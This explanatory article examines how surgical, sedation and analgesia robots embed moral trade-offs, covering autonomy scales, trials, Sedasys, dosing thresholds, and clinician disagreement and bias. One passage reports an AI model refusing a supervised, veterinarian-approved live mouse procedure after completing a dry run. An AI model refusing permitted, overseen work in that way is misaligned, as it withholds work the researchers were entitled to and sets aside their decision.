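# Judging whether surgical and other high-stakes robots make correct moral decisions

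## What robots in medicine and rescue decide for themselves

Medical robots are powered machines that act on a patient's body, or assist someone who does, under some mixture of human control and software. Most surgical robots in hospitals hold instruments for surgeons. Others guide biopsy needles, mill bone for artificial knees or harvest hair follicles, and researchers have imagined machines that would nurse the sick, treat wounded soldiers or search the rubble after an earthquake. As software does more of this work, it also makes more of the choices that doctors, nurses and medics used to make. These include where to cut, but also how much pain a person has to bear and whether a patient's wishes outweigh a doctor's instructions. People who have thought hard about the last two questions do not always agree.

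A robot makes a moral decision when its choice trades off people's welfare, wishes, rights or fair treatment, whether or not its designers saw it that way. For example, an engineer who limits how hard a gripper can pull on a bile duct is trading off the risk of tearing the duct against the risk of leaving the operation unfinished, even if the engineer was thinking only about motors.

### The scale from 0 to 5

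The number of moral decisions a robot makes depends partly on how much it does without a person. Surgeons and engineers usually describe this with a six-level autonomy scale that Yang and colleagues proposed for surgery in 2017. It runs from level 0, where a person controls every movement, to level 5, where the robot does the whole task alone. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) explains each level with examples, and *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses a close variant to sort the robots on the US market.

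| Level | Who does what | A system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements | da Vinci, the most familiar surgical robot |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon moves the instruments; the robot guides or restrains the motion | A magnetic colonoscope (research platform) in its normal mode |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out a task that the surgeon has specified, then hands control back | CorPath GRX, which automates small movements of devices inside arteries |
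| 3, conditional autonomy | The software draws up a plan for the individual patient; the surgeon approves it and watches the robot carry it out | TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot plans a whole intervention, performs it and revises the plan, while a surgeon oversees | None that either review found |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot operates with no person involved | None that either review found |

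One machine can move between levels of autonomy. The colonoscope's operator steers it by hand until the tip has to bend back on itself to show the colon behind it. An algorithm then tracks the tip and moves the external magnet on its own. The device is at level 2 during this maneuver.

Reviewers also assign different autonomy levels to the same robot. Lee and colleagues put surgeon-controlled robots such as da Vinci at level 1, not 0. They put AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, at level 2, while *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) puts it at level 3. The latter paper calls level 2 robots "enhancers" of a surgeon's skill and level 3 robots "performers".

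The sharpest dispute is about the top of the scale. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, argue that level 4 is already routine. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, then the lasers cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. They also place bone milling and radiosurgery at level 4. They argue that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators effectively work at level 5, because these devices sense, decide and act for years without a clinician taking part in the decisions.

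Much of this disagreement is about words. Gumbs and colleagues look at whether a hand or a machine physically changes the tissue. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues reserve level 4 for a robot that makes its own plan from data gathered before and during the operation, which excludes a laser running a surgeon's settings. The stricter definition is more useful for studying moral decisions because it depends on who chose what to do rather than who did it. The defibrillator is a difficult case for that definition, though, because the device alone determines when to give a shock, the shock can hurt badly, and withholding it can kill.

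A technical report on medical electrical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, describes autonomy in more detail than the levels do. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the report divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. With TSolution One, the software generates a plan, the surgeon accepts or changes it, the robot cuts and the surgeon watches. The surgeon therefore makes the decision, but starts from the software's plan. If the software never proposes a cut that would spare more bone, quite possibly nobody will consider it.

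### What hospitals use and what laboratories have shown

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at level 1 autonomy, four at level 2 and three at level 3, although the FDA officially describes surgical robots as having no autonomy. The level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles. In March 2025, Khanna and colleagues used the same count and noted that most of the autonomous procedures involve hard tissue and fairly simple manipulation. The count is now three years old, but nothing suggests that a level 4 surgical robot has reached patients since. On 1 December 2026, HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* still described a fully autonomous operation on a person as a long way off.

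Autonomous surgery on soft tissue, which shifts and stretches under the instruments, is still confined to the laboratory. In *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, Saeidi, Opfermann and Kam (2021) described STAR, a level 3 robot that used keyhole surgery to sew together the cut ends of bowel in living pigs. The software generates suturing plans, and the operator chooses among them. According to Rivero-Moreno and colleagues, if the tissue moves beyond a set threshold, the robot prompts the surgeon to decide whether to make a new plan.

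The best-known result since then is *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a gallbladder surgery system with two layers of learned software. The upper layer gives instructions in ordinary language, such as to move the left gripper closer, and the lower layer turns them into motion. When the upper layer detects a problem, it sends a corrective instruction instead of the next task. According to the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations with more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

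The team then tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not been trained on, all outside the animal's body. It completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on all eight without human intervention. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) counts 17 tasks in that stage. ZME Science reported that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one recorded instance, the clip applier went for both tubes at once, and a corrective instruction redirected it to one. Axel Krieger, who led the work, told Science Friday that the team had compared the robot with only one surgeon, and that the robot was slower because it ran at a pace that let people step in. Eight trials is also a small sample, since a robot that failed three times in ten would still succeed eight times in a row about once in 17 attempts.

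The humanoid robots used to operate on live animals in July 2026 had no comparable autonomy, despite their human shape. In Liang, Thareja and colleagues' *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), a senior surgeon at a console steered a humanoid robot through two gallbladder removals in live pigs, spending 56 minutes in active control during the first operation and 32 during the second. The team placed the clips by conventional keyhole technique because no clip applier fitted the robot. The second pig had a minor bile leak and some bleeding from the liver bed, which the team controlled. In bench tests, the instrument tip strayed from a straight line by 1.3 mm and from a circle by about 10 mm. A second humanoid briefly held the camera and tissue in the first operation, but a human assistant did most of the bedside work. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid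 Robots to Perform Live Surgery* overstated the second robot's role by announcing that two humanoids had completed two surgeries.

The US government is now paying for machines much higher on the scale. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) opened its Autonomous Interventions and Robotics programme on 20 November 2025 (Stanton, 2025, *Federal program solicits autonomous robotic surgery technology proposals*). In August 2026 it named seven teams that will share up to $175.3 million over five years. Their main target is thrombectomy, in which a specialist removes a clot from a blocked vessel in the brain. According to ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics*, 335,000 Americans a year are eligible for the treatment but only 12% of them get it, largely because specialists are too few and too far away. Four teams are building robots to perform thrombectomies, one is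 building a simulated testbed for those robots, and two are working on tiny robots that move through the body.

The contracts set more modest goals than the programme's slogan of entire interventions without direct human input. ARPA-H expects autonomous capabilities in a benchtop or biological model after 24 months, and fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months. Meeting every goal in 2031 would therefore not require treating a living patient. The contractors also differ over the aim. Hodson (2026) reports that Siemens Healthineers intends its robot to work without direct human input, while Philips, in IO+'s *Philips wins up to $33.7M US grant for robotic stroke care* (2026), describes a system that works under expert clinical supervision. Many surgeons would want to keep that supervision. Prokar Dasgupta, a urological surgeon, insists in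 *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery* (2026) that human surgeons must remain the chief decision-makers.

Software has begun to choose treatments, which is closer to a moral decision than moving a clip applier. In October 2026 NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* described an experiment in which an AI agent, a model that can operate tools, chose from a list of 19 gene therapies for a mouse with epilepsy. The agent then worked out where in the brain to inject the therapy and drove the motorised rig. A surgeon opened the skull, and a veterinarian approved every irreversible step. ARPA-H has also funded AI agents that would adjust heart patients' medication without a cardiologist's oversight, according to TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program*. Although those agents don't control a robot body, letting a machine change a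 dose while no doctor is watching already raises much of the same problem as a robot nurse would.

### Two cases about pain

In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, describes a cancer patient who begs a robot nurse for more morphine when the robot cannot reach the supervising doctor who would have to approve it. Another dose might relieve the patient's pain, but morphine also slows breathing and could cause serious harm. The robot has to weigh the patient's suffering and clear request against safety and the doctor's authority. Waiting for the doctor is also a decision, and it prolongs the patient's pain.

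The other case comes from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's account of a project for the US Office of Naval Research. A robot medic is taking urgently needed medication to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone. Stopping will delay the delivery. If the robot stops, it finds that bleeding inside the thigh could kill the Marine unless it applies traction, a steady pull that realigns the broken bone. Traction will cause intense pain, which raises the question of whether the robot may apply it.

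Both robots are imaginary, and the cases are not equally hard. A case is settled when informed people, the law and professional rules agree on what a carer may do, and contested when informed and careful people disagree about the right choice even when they agree on the facts. Traction looks settled if the Marine is conscious and consents and the delay will harm nobody at the field hospital, because medics routinely cause pain to save lives. It becomes contested if the Marine screams at the robot to stop, or if someone else may die because the medication arrives late.

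The morphine case contains both kinds of question. No robot nurse may give a dose that will probably stop the patient's breathing. But two nurses could disagree about whether it may give a modest extra dose that the doctor would very likely have approved, even if they agreed on the pain score, the risk to breathing and the chance of finding the doctor within the hour.

Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University, who led the naval project, described moral competence as an ability to work with "the laws and societal conventions on which humans tend to agree". A robot could fully have that ability and still be unable to decide what to do about the modest extra dose.

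### Four kinds of machine

Robots also differ in whether they reason about morality. The philosopher James Moor drew the standard distinctions in 2006. An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose work has moral consequences, intended or not. An *implicit ethical agent* behaves acceptably because its designers decided beforehand how it should act and built that in. An *explicit ethical agent* represents moral considerations and reasons with them to decide what to do. A *full moral agent*, as we take an ordinary adult to be, has consciousness, intentions and free will, and can answer for its actions.

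All surgical robots in clinical use have ethical impact, and those with moral safeguards are implicit ethical agents. AquaBeam, for example, cannot cut outside the contours a surgeon has drawn. Malle's example of the simplest machine morality is an iron that switches itself off. Hospitals already handle part of the morphine case implicitly, with a pump that gives a dose when the patient presses a button unless too little time has passed since the last one.

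Some of the stroke robots will follow the same approach. Elliot Hawkes, an engineer on the UC San Diego-led team, told the Santa Barbara Independent (*Brain Surgery by Autonomous Robot?*, 2026) that training a robot to match a human surgeon did not seem feasible in about five years. A stiff tool steered the wrong way can puncture a vessel, so the team is building a soft one that grows through the vessels like a vine. If the soft tool cannot puncture a vessel, the software does not have to account for that risk.

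Explicit ethical agents are still research projects. Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer set out to build one that would check every decision very quickly using simple logic. If the check found a moral difficulty, the agent would start reasoning more slowly in a richer logic. Bringsjord argued that this extra reasoning was needed because no finite set of rules written in advance can anticipate every situation. Lee and colleagues describe nothing like this in the level 2 and level 3 robots.

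Language models are somewhat harder to classify. NDTV reports that in the mouse experiment, Anthropic's model Opus 5 completed a dry run with water and graph paper but declined the live procedure, on the ground that an interruption might leave the animal with a needle in its brain. This looks like explicit moral reasoning, but it is not known whether the stated reason produced the refusal. Another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, went ahead with the live procedure. Nobody has shown that any existing machine is a full moral agent.

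### Tests without an answer key

Engineers check a system in two established ways. Verification shows that it does what its written specification says, and validation shows that the specification is the one people should want. Suppose a hospital specifies that its robot nurse must never give more than a certain amount of morphine in four hours without a doctor's approval. Verifying the robot means showing that no sequence of requests, sensor faults or clock errors can make it exceed that limit without approval. The robot could pass and still leave a dying patient in agony for three hours. Only validation can catch the error in the specification, whether the hospital chose the wrong number or should not have used a fixed number for dying patients at all.

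Testing serves both purposes, and it normally compares what a machine did with what it should have done. This was easy for the gallbladder robot, since a surgeon can look at the tissue and see whether the clips and cuts are in the right places. Testers can make the same comparison in moral cases where the right answer is settled. For example, a tester can play a patient who asks the robot nurse for a lethal dose, and the robot fails if it supplies one.

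The tester has no reference answer for the modest extra dose. A thousand simulated patients would yield exact records of pain, breathing and waiting time, and two careful clinicians could still read the same record and mark it differently. Averaging their marks gives a useful score for agreement with clinicians, though someone who thinks the patient's own wishes should decide will reject that measure. More trials would reduce uncertainty about what the robot does, but they would not establish whether the dose is right.

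## Finding the moral choices inside the machine

An assessor has to find a robot's moral decisions before testing them, and design files rarely label them as moral. Engineers record most of them as settings, such as a force limit, a starting dose or a confidence score below which the software stops. Many settings are purely technical, but others are value-laden thresholds, numbers that determine how much of one harm to risk in order to avoid another. One way to identify these thresholds is to check whether raising the number would expose patients to one kind of harm and lowering it would expose them to another. If so, whoever chose the number made a trade-off between those harms.

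### Choice points in a gallbladder removal

In a routine keyhole gallbladder removal, the surgeon frees the gallbladder's duct and artery from the surrounding tissue, clips and cuts both, and peels the organ off the liver. The worst common mistake is cutting the main bile duct, which drains the liver, instead of the gallbladder's own duct. Inflammation makes this mistake more likely by sticking the structures together. Most of the moral choices therefore come up when the operation stops being routine.

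| Choice point | What the surgeon trades off | Where the choice could sit in software |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or stop | Finishing today against the risk of cutting the wrong duct | The confidence the vision model needs before the robot clips; the number of retries |
| Accept bleeding or convert to open surgery | Blood loss and a poor view against a larger wound and slower recovery | The amount of blood in the camera image that triggers an alarm |
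| Remove all or part of the gallbladder | Injury near the bile duct against a remnant that may leak or form new stones | The penalty for leaving tissue behind in the planning software |
| Act on an unexpected finding without consent | Sparing the patient a second operation against the patient's right to decide | The list of tasks the robot may start without asking |

Suppose the robot clips a duct only when its vision model is at least 95% confident that it has found the right one. Raising this threshold to 99% would probably prevent some injuries, but the robot would also abandon more operations, and those patients would need a surgeon to take over or a second procedure. An engineer who tries to avoid this tradeoff by choosing the threshold with the fewest total errors is treating a needless stop and a severed bile duct as equally bad, even though surgeons consider the severed duct worse.

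Some of these cases are settled. A surgeon may not knowingly cut a duct that nobody has identified, and may stop life-threatening bleeding without waking the patient to ask. But two careful surgeons can disagree about whether to leave part of an inflamed gallbladder behind. It is also difficult to decide whether to sample a suspicious lump on the liver if the consent form doesn't cover it. Taking a sample now could spare the patient a second anaesthetic, but the patient might have wanted to discuss it first.

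SRT-H, the robot that worked on pig gallbladders, faced almost none of these choices, since organs on a bench do not bleed and there was no patient whose wishes mattered. The usual scoring methods would not have revealed the choices either. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* reports that the standard scales rate technical skills such as depth perception and tissue handling. The paper largely sets non-technical skills aside, on the ground that they cannot be interpreted for an autonomous system, but knowing when to stop is mostly a non-technical skill. It also notes that an expert surgeon's patients may die more often than a beginner's because the expert accepts riskier cases. Similarly, a robot that hands every difficult gallbladder to a person will have an excellent success rate if testers count only the operations it finished.

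### What a 1% risk limit implies

Drug dosing makes the trade-off easier to calculate. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any real device.

Take the robot nurse and the request for more morphine. The robot estimates the probability that another dose will dangerously depress the patient's breathing. If it gives the dose, the expected harm is that probability multiplied by the harm of breathing depression. If it withholds the dose, the harm is the untreated pain. Giving the dose therefore does less expected harm when:

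probability of dangerous breathing depression < (harm of untreated pain) / (harm of breathing depression)

Someone who thinks the breathing depression would be 50 times as bad as the pain should accept a risk of up to 1 in 50, or 2%. Someone who thinks it would be 200 times as bad should stop at 0.5%. If the patient's risk is 0.8%, the first person gives the dose and the second withholds it, although they agree on every medical fact. A designer who fixes the limit at 1% has in effect judged the breathing depression to be 100 times as bad as the pain, even if they picked 1% only because it is a round number.

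A fixed limit also doesn't account for how long the patient will have to wait. Suppose 1 to 100 is the right ratio for an hour of pain, and the harm grows in proportion to time. The limit should then be 3% if the doctor is three hours away and about 0.17% if the doctor is ten minutes away. Errors in the robot's risk estimates also change the effective limit. If the true risk is always twice what the software calculates, a nominal limit of 1% is really 2%, and the robot is acting on a ratio of 1 to 50.

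The formula assumes that the dose would certainly relieve the pain, and that both harms can be measured on one scale. Someone who thinks a competent patient's request should decide the matter may reject the second assumption. They can still use the calculation to see what trade-off the device makes.

### Sedasys

Sedasys was a sedation machine made by Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company. It gave propofol, a fast-acting anaesthetic, to adults having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut. It was partly a closed-loop system, meaning one that measures a signal, compares it with a target or limit, adjusts the dose and measures again.

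According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a loading dose from the patient's weight and delivered it over three minutes. It then tracked oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested the patient's responsiveness by playing a sound and vibrating a handset that the patient had to squeeze.

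If a patient's blood oxygen fell to 92%, Sedasys paused the propofol and later resumed it at a lower rate. If oxygen fell further or breathing stopped for too long, it shut off the drug until a clinician restarted it. Low blood pressure set off an alarm but did not change the dose, because the cause might be a fainting reflex, which reducing the propofol would not help.

The US National Science Foundation's *Case study* explains that Sedasys could lower the sedative dose by itself, but only a clinician could raise it. The machine therefore corrected oversedation automatically but left a person to notice when a patient was in discomfort. This design is sensible if too much sedation is much worse than too little, but it is still a moral choice.

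Ethicon made another choice when it added a button for treating brief discomfort. Each press delivered an extra 0.25 mg of propofol per kilogram, and the machine blocked a press only if it came within 90 seconds of the last one. If the patient had stopped breathing, the machine displayed a warning but still delivered the dose. Clinicians used the button in 77% of the colonoscopies in the main trial.

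That trial randomised 1,000 patients at eight sites to Sedasys or to the usual combination of a sedative and an opioid. The primary outcome was a score that combined how far and how long a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%. Among colonoscopy patients, the score averaged 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with usual care. The difference among upper-gut patients was not statistically significant. Sedasys patients recovered faster but were not significantly more satisfied. Satisfaction was a secondary outcome, so it could not have decided the trial.

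Worryingly, 12 of 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 (1.0%) under usual care. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly one trial in ten.

Experts disagreed about whether these results justified approval. In May 2009 an advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions, but the FDA rejected the machine in 2010, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported. The agency approved it in May 2013 based on the same trial. By then Ethicon had a new training programme, and the FDA required an anaesthesia professional to be on site for emergencies. In the morphine formula, a nearby rescuer makes excessive sedation less harmful, so a regulator can reasonably accept a higher probability of it.

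The FDA also set a threshold for removing the requirement for an anaesthesia professional. Ethicon would have had to study 7,430 patients and show with 99% confidence that these professionals had to rescue no more than 1 in 1,000. The summary gives no reason for the 1-in-1,000 limit. The panel had also voted 6 to 4 to exclude patients over 70, but the FDA and Ethicon agreed to restrict use based on patients' general health instead.

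Ethicon launched Sedasys in October 2014 and withdrew it in March 2016. The company denied that safety was the reason, and Gapinski (2016) describes a plausible commercial reason. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional, but the professional could bill separately, while the machine's costs came out of the fee for the whole procedure. One Seattle hospital had used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and reported greater efficiency and patient satisfaction. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that Ethicon had set the thresholds wrongly.

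### Closed-loop pain relief

A patient under general anaesthesia cannot report pain, so a machine that gives painkillers during surgery needs another signal. Researchers usually try to measure nociception, the body's response to injury. Heart rate is a common guide, but *Reliability of nociceptive monitors vs. standard practice during general anesthesia* cautions that many things besides injury affect it. Several companies sell monitors that calculate an index from signals such as variation in the time between heartbeats or the skin's electrical conductance.

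In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025) tested a closed-loop system that uses one of these indices to give remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. The paper prints the system's rules in full. The index runs from 0 to 100, and lower values suggest more nociception. The system aims to keep the index between 50 and 75. It raises the infusion rate in small steps when the index is low and falling, and lowers the rate when the index is too high. A sharp drop below 50 triggers a ten-second burst of extra drug.

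Blood pressure takes priority over all of this. When systolic pressure is below 100 mmHg and falling, the system cuts the infusion by the fraction

(previous pressure − current pressure) / (previous pressure − 80)

If pressure drops from 100 to 90, for example, the infusion halves. It stops if pressure falls below 80 or the heart rate falls below 45. No sign of nociception, however strong, can override these rules. Most anaesthetists would probably agree with that priority for an unconscious patient, since low blood pressure can damage organs. It would be much harder to defend for a dying patient who is awake and in agony.

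Hureau and colleagues randomised 52 patients having burn surgery to the automatic system or to an anaesthetist who used the same index. The automatic group received about 18% less remifentanil, and pain over the next two hours was similar. More patients in the automatic group had episodes of abnormal heart rate or blood pressure (12 of 26, against 8 of 26). Among patients who had them, these episodes took up 4.2% of the operation in the automatic group and 19.4% in the manual group. Anaesthetists had to interrupt the automatic mode in nine patients to give an extra dose.

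Hureau and colleagues chose the amount of opioid used as the primary outcome, partly because they expected clinicians to accept automation only if it used no more of the drug than they did themselves. That is a reasonable way to persuade clinicians, but a patient might care more about waking without pain.

Other recent trials gave the index to a person instead of a pump, which helps to show whether following it benefits patients:

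- Windpassinger, Prusak and colleagues (2026), in *Pupillary Pain Index-Guided Postoperative Pain Therapy in ENT Surgery*, randomised 62 patients. In the guided group, clinicians measured how much the pupil widened after small electric shocks and gave an opioid before the patient woke if the score was above 3. Over the next two hours these patients used an average of 4.9 mg of opioid, against 6.5 mg in the control group, and rated their pain at 2.0 out of 10 instead of 2.6. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the guided group had already received more of the same opioid during the operation.
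- Koschmieder, Pinnschmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid administration guided by Surgical Pleth Index*, randomised 80 patients who also had regional anaesthesia, and found no reduction in opioid use and no difference in pain.
- ReachMD's *Nociception-Guided Opioids In Laparoscopic Endometriosis Surgery* (2026) describes a study with similar opioid use and pain scores in both groups.
- *Intraoperative use of the machine learning-derived nociception level monitor* pools two trials in major abdominal surgery and reports less pain in the first 90 minutes after guided dosing.

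On this evidence, guided dosing may help after some painful operations, but nobody should treat the indices as measurements of pain. Researchers disagree about what one of them means. *Using an artificial intelligence‐based device to investigate pain outcomes in robotic prostatectomy* defines significant nociception as an index of 25 or more for at least a minute, and calls the index a validated marker of pain. *Intraoperative Nociception Monitoring Using the NoL Index* uses 25 as the top of its target range, but says its study does not validate the index as a surrogate for pain.

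Closed-loop systems are better established for controlling unconsciousness. Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, describes a meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. The automated systems kept a brain-activity index within 10 points of its target for 17.6% longer and reduced the time patients spent too deeply anaesthetised. This is good evidence that machines can hold a target better than people can. Whether the target is right is a separate question, and a target based on one signal leaves a lot out. For example, a cancer patient might accept some pain to stay awake while relatives visit, and a heartbeat index doesn't measure that preference.

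### Ethical hazard analysis

Designers can also look for moral choices before they build anything. *BS 8611:2023* (2023) is the current edition of the British Standards Institution (BSI) guidance on doing this, and it covers the whole life of a robot, including medical robots. Its guidance is for designers to look for ethical hazards, including psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones, and then eliminate or reduce the risks. The 2023 revision changed several parts to help users identify those risks.

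The edition it replaced, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), roughly followed the order of an ordinary safety analysis, from ethical risk assessment through protective measures, design recommendations, and verification and validation to information for users. A team designing the robot nurse might list hazards such as a patient who lies in pain for hours, a patient who believes the robot cares about them, and relatives who visit less because the robot is there. The team would judge how likely and serious each hazard is. It might then make the robot call a second doctor after 15 minutes, test that feature with staff and patients, and explain the remaining risks in the manual.

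Listing hazards would catch many problems that a purely technical review would miss. But it handles trade-offs poorly, because reducing one hazard can increase another. Reviewers can't tell from the list how much risk to breathing is acceptable to relieve a given amount of pain.

Covering safety and ethics in separate standards creates another gap. BSI says that physical hazards imply ethical ones, but it leaves safety elements to the safety standards. A morphine limit looks like a safety element, so the safety engineers may check that the breathing risk is low enough. The people doing the ethical analysis may then assume that the engineers have dealt with the limit, so nobody considers the pain it leaves untreated. A team can partly fix this by writing down both the harm each limit prevents and the harm it could cause, though it will still miss hazards that none of its members think of.

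### Signs of a missed choice

Unexplained constants are the easiest sign to look for. In the Lille system, for instance, the burst of remifentanil equals twice the current infusion rate plus 0.0375 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The trial report gives no reason for the 0.0375, although the group published more about the design elsewhere. The automatic system's target index is 50 to 75, while the anaesthetists in the same trial aimed for 50 to 70. These numbers may have good technical explanations. An assessor should ask for them, then change each number in a simulation to see whether any patient ends up worse off.

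Defaults copied from past practice are harder to recognize as moral choices because they look well supported. Hureau and colleagues say they took their initial dose of 1 microgram per kilogram from what was standard before newer pumps arrived. Long use is some evidence that a dose is tolerable, but clinicians chose this one for a setting in which they watched the patient and adjusted it by eye. A machine may not make the same adjustments. Past practice can also carry biases, since clinicians have treated some groups' pain worse than others'.

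Different outcomes for different groups can reveal a choice that nobody wrote down. In the pupil trial, women had a median score of 5 before waking and men had 2.5, so a single cut-off of 3 would give more opioid to the typical woman but not to the typical man. Perhaps the women's bodies were responding more strongly to the surgery, in which case the right people got the drug. Or perhaps the index runs higher in women even when their response is the same, and some of them received opioids they did not need. Women and men reported similar pain over the next two hours, but 62 patients are too few to show which explanation is right. A larger study could check whether men and women with the same score and the same treatment wake with the same amount of pain.

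Sometimes the affected group is missing from the data. The Sedasys handset did not suit some patients with poor hearing, severe arthritis or an amputation, so Ethicon added a mode in which a clinician judged whether the patient was responsive. Ethicon tried this mode on 20 people, not all of whom had such an impairment, and set no minimum number of such patients for the main trial. That trial also excluded people with a body mass index of 35 or more, people with diagnosed sleep apnoea and people whose primary language was not English. The FDA found that the oxygen results did not depend on sex, race or age, but that finding does not cover the people the trial excluded.

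## Choosing a standard when people disagree

An assessor who has found a 1% risk limit in a robot nurse, or a 95% confidence threshold in a surgical robot, still needs a standard to judge it by. The main options are the law and professional codes, the judgement of ethicists, what clinicians do in practice, the patient's own values, a moral theory, and a fair procedure for settling disagreements. In most cases all six lead to the same judgement. They may lead to different judgements about whether to give the modest extra dose of morphine, so the assessor has to know how far to trust each one.

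### Law and professional codes

Laws and professional codes are a sensible place to start. Public bodies make them, anyone can read them before the robot acts, and hospitals must obey the law even when ethicists disagree with it. In the essay collection *Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015), Tatjana Kochetkova proposes limiting medical machines to "consensus cases", which existing professional codes cover. This would avoid many problems, but routine care on a cancer ward can turn into the morphine case within minutes, while the robot is already treating the patient.

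The law may also leave open the question that matters to the patient. Nurses generally may not give an opioid beyond what a prescriber has ordered, so a robot nurse that gave the extra dose would probably be breaking the rules. Those rules establish who may authorise the dose, but not whether the hospital ought to leave the patient in pain. The hospital could write a standing order that allows a limited extra dose when no doctor answers, but it would have to choose the limit itself, because existing rules don't set one.

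### Ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, prefer to rely on trained ethicists. In one of their cases, a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and a reminder system must decide whether to tell the overseer. The Andersons took the right answer, that the system should not tell, from the work of two biomedical ethicists. They then had software learn a general rule from verdicts like this one. They think people who have reflected long and deeply on ethics have real expertise, and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of dilemmas.

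In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim reply that moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details, and that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than anyone else's. Their evidence about ethicists is thin. As they admit in a footnote, it comes from research on whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs, and someone can judge other people's cases well without behaving especially well.

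Their other, more serious objection is that there is no verdict to copy when ethicists disagree. The Andersons respond that machines should not decide such cases, but Hooker and Kim point out that not deciding is itself a choice, as when the robot nurse waits for the doctor.

### What clinicians actually do

Engineers often aim to match good clinicians. This is defensible because experienced clinicians know things that nobody has written into a code, and hospitals already have records of what they did. But clinicians often make very different decisions about the same patient.

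Sacks and colleagues, in *Surgeon Perception of Risk and Benefit in the Decision to Operate* (2016), gave 767 US surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. The share who would operate ranged from 49% to 85%. According to HealthExec's *Surgeons' perceptions of risk of operations vary widely*, the surgeons were almost evenly divided on three of the four. In a smaller exercise in *Factors Affecting Surgical Decision-making*, nine neurosurgeons proposed six different plans, and six orthopaedic surgeons proposed six more. Both studies used cases chosen to divide people, so they provide little evidence about routine operations, but contested cases are the ones an assessor needs help with.

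Some of this disagreement is about facts. In the study by Sacks and colleagues, differences in surgeons' estimates of risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions. The rest could reflect different values, different training or plain inconsistency. *Substantial Variation in Decision Making to Perform Subacromial Decompression Surgery* shows a starker pattern. Between 4% and 25% of respondents would operate on a painful shoulder, depending on the case. Those who would operate typically estimated a 70% to 79% chance of benefit, compared with 15% to 29% among those who would not. These estimates can't all be right, and a good trial could settle much of the dispute without anyone changing their values. However, some surgeons may have decided to operate first and raised their estimates afterwards.

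Clinicians also treat similar pain differently in different people. *Inequities in Opioid Administration by Race and Ethnicity for Hospitalized Patients* (Rambachan and Fang, 2025) examined 13,058 stays on the general medicine service of a San Francisco hospital. Before adjustment, Black patients received the most opioids, averaging the equivalent of 81.3 mg of morphine a day, compared with 57.9 mg for White patients and 12.9 mg for Asian patients. After adjustment for pain scores, substance use disorders, earlier prescriptions and other differences, Black patients received 44.9 mg a day less than White patients, and Asian patients received 61.3 mg less.

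The exact size of these gaps is somewhat uncertain because it depends heavily on the statistical model. The adjusted average for White patients, 128.1 mg, is more than twice what they actually received. The direction of the gaps is more certain, because they remained when Rambachan and Fang excluded everyone taking methadone or buprenorphine. They also excluded patients receiving hospice or intensive comfort care, so the study doesn't cover cases like the dying patient who begs for morphine.

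Other research points the same way:

- *Disparities in Pain Evaluation and Treatment During Labor* reports that Black women had slightly higher pain scores than White women but were less likely to receive pain medication, even after adjustment for those scores.
- *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pharmacologic and Non‐Pharmacologic Pain Management* finds that older Black, Asian and Pacific Islander cancer survivors in the US used less pain treatment than White survivors.
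- *Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference, Pain Treatment Satisfaction* cites an estimate that discrimination by individual providers accounts for about 60% of the gap between Black and White patients in opioid prescriptions for back pain.

A robot trained to match these records would learn to give some people less relief because of their race. Correcting the records is hard because a gap between two groups doesn't show which group got the right dose. Clinicians may have undertreated Black patients, overtreated White ones, or done both.

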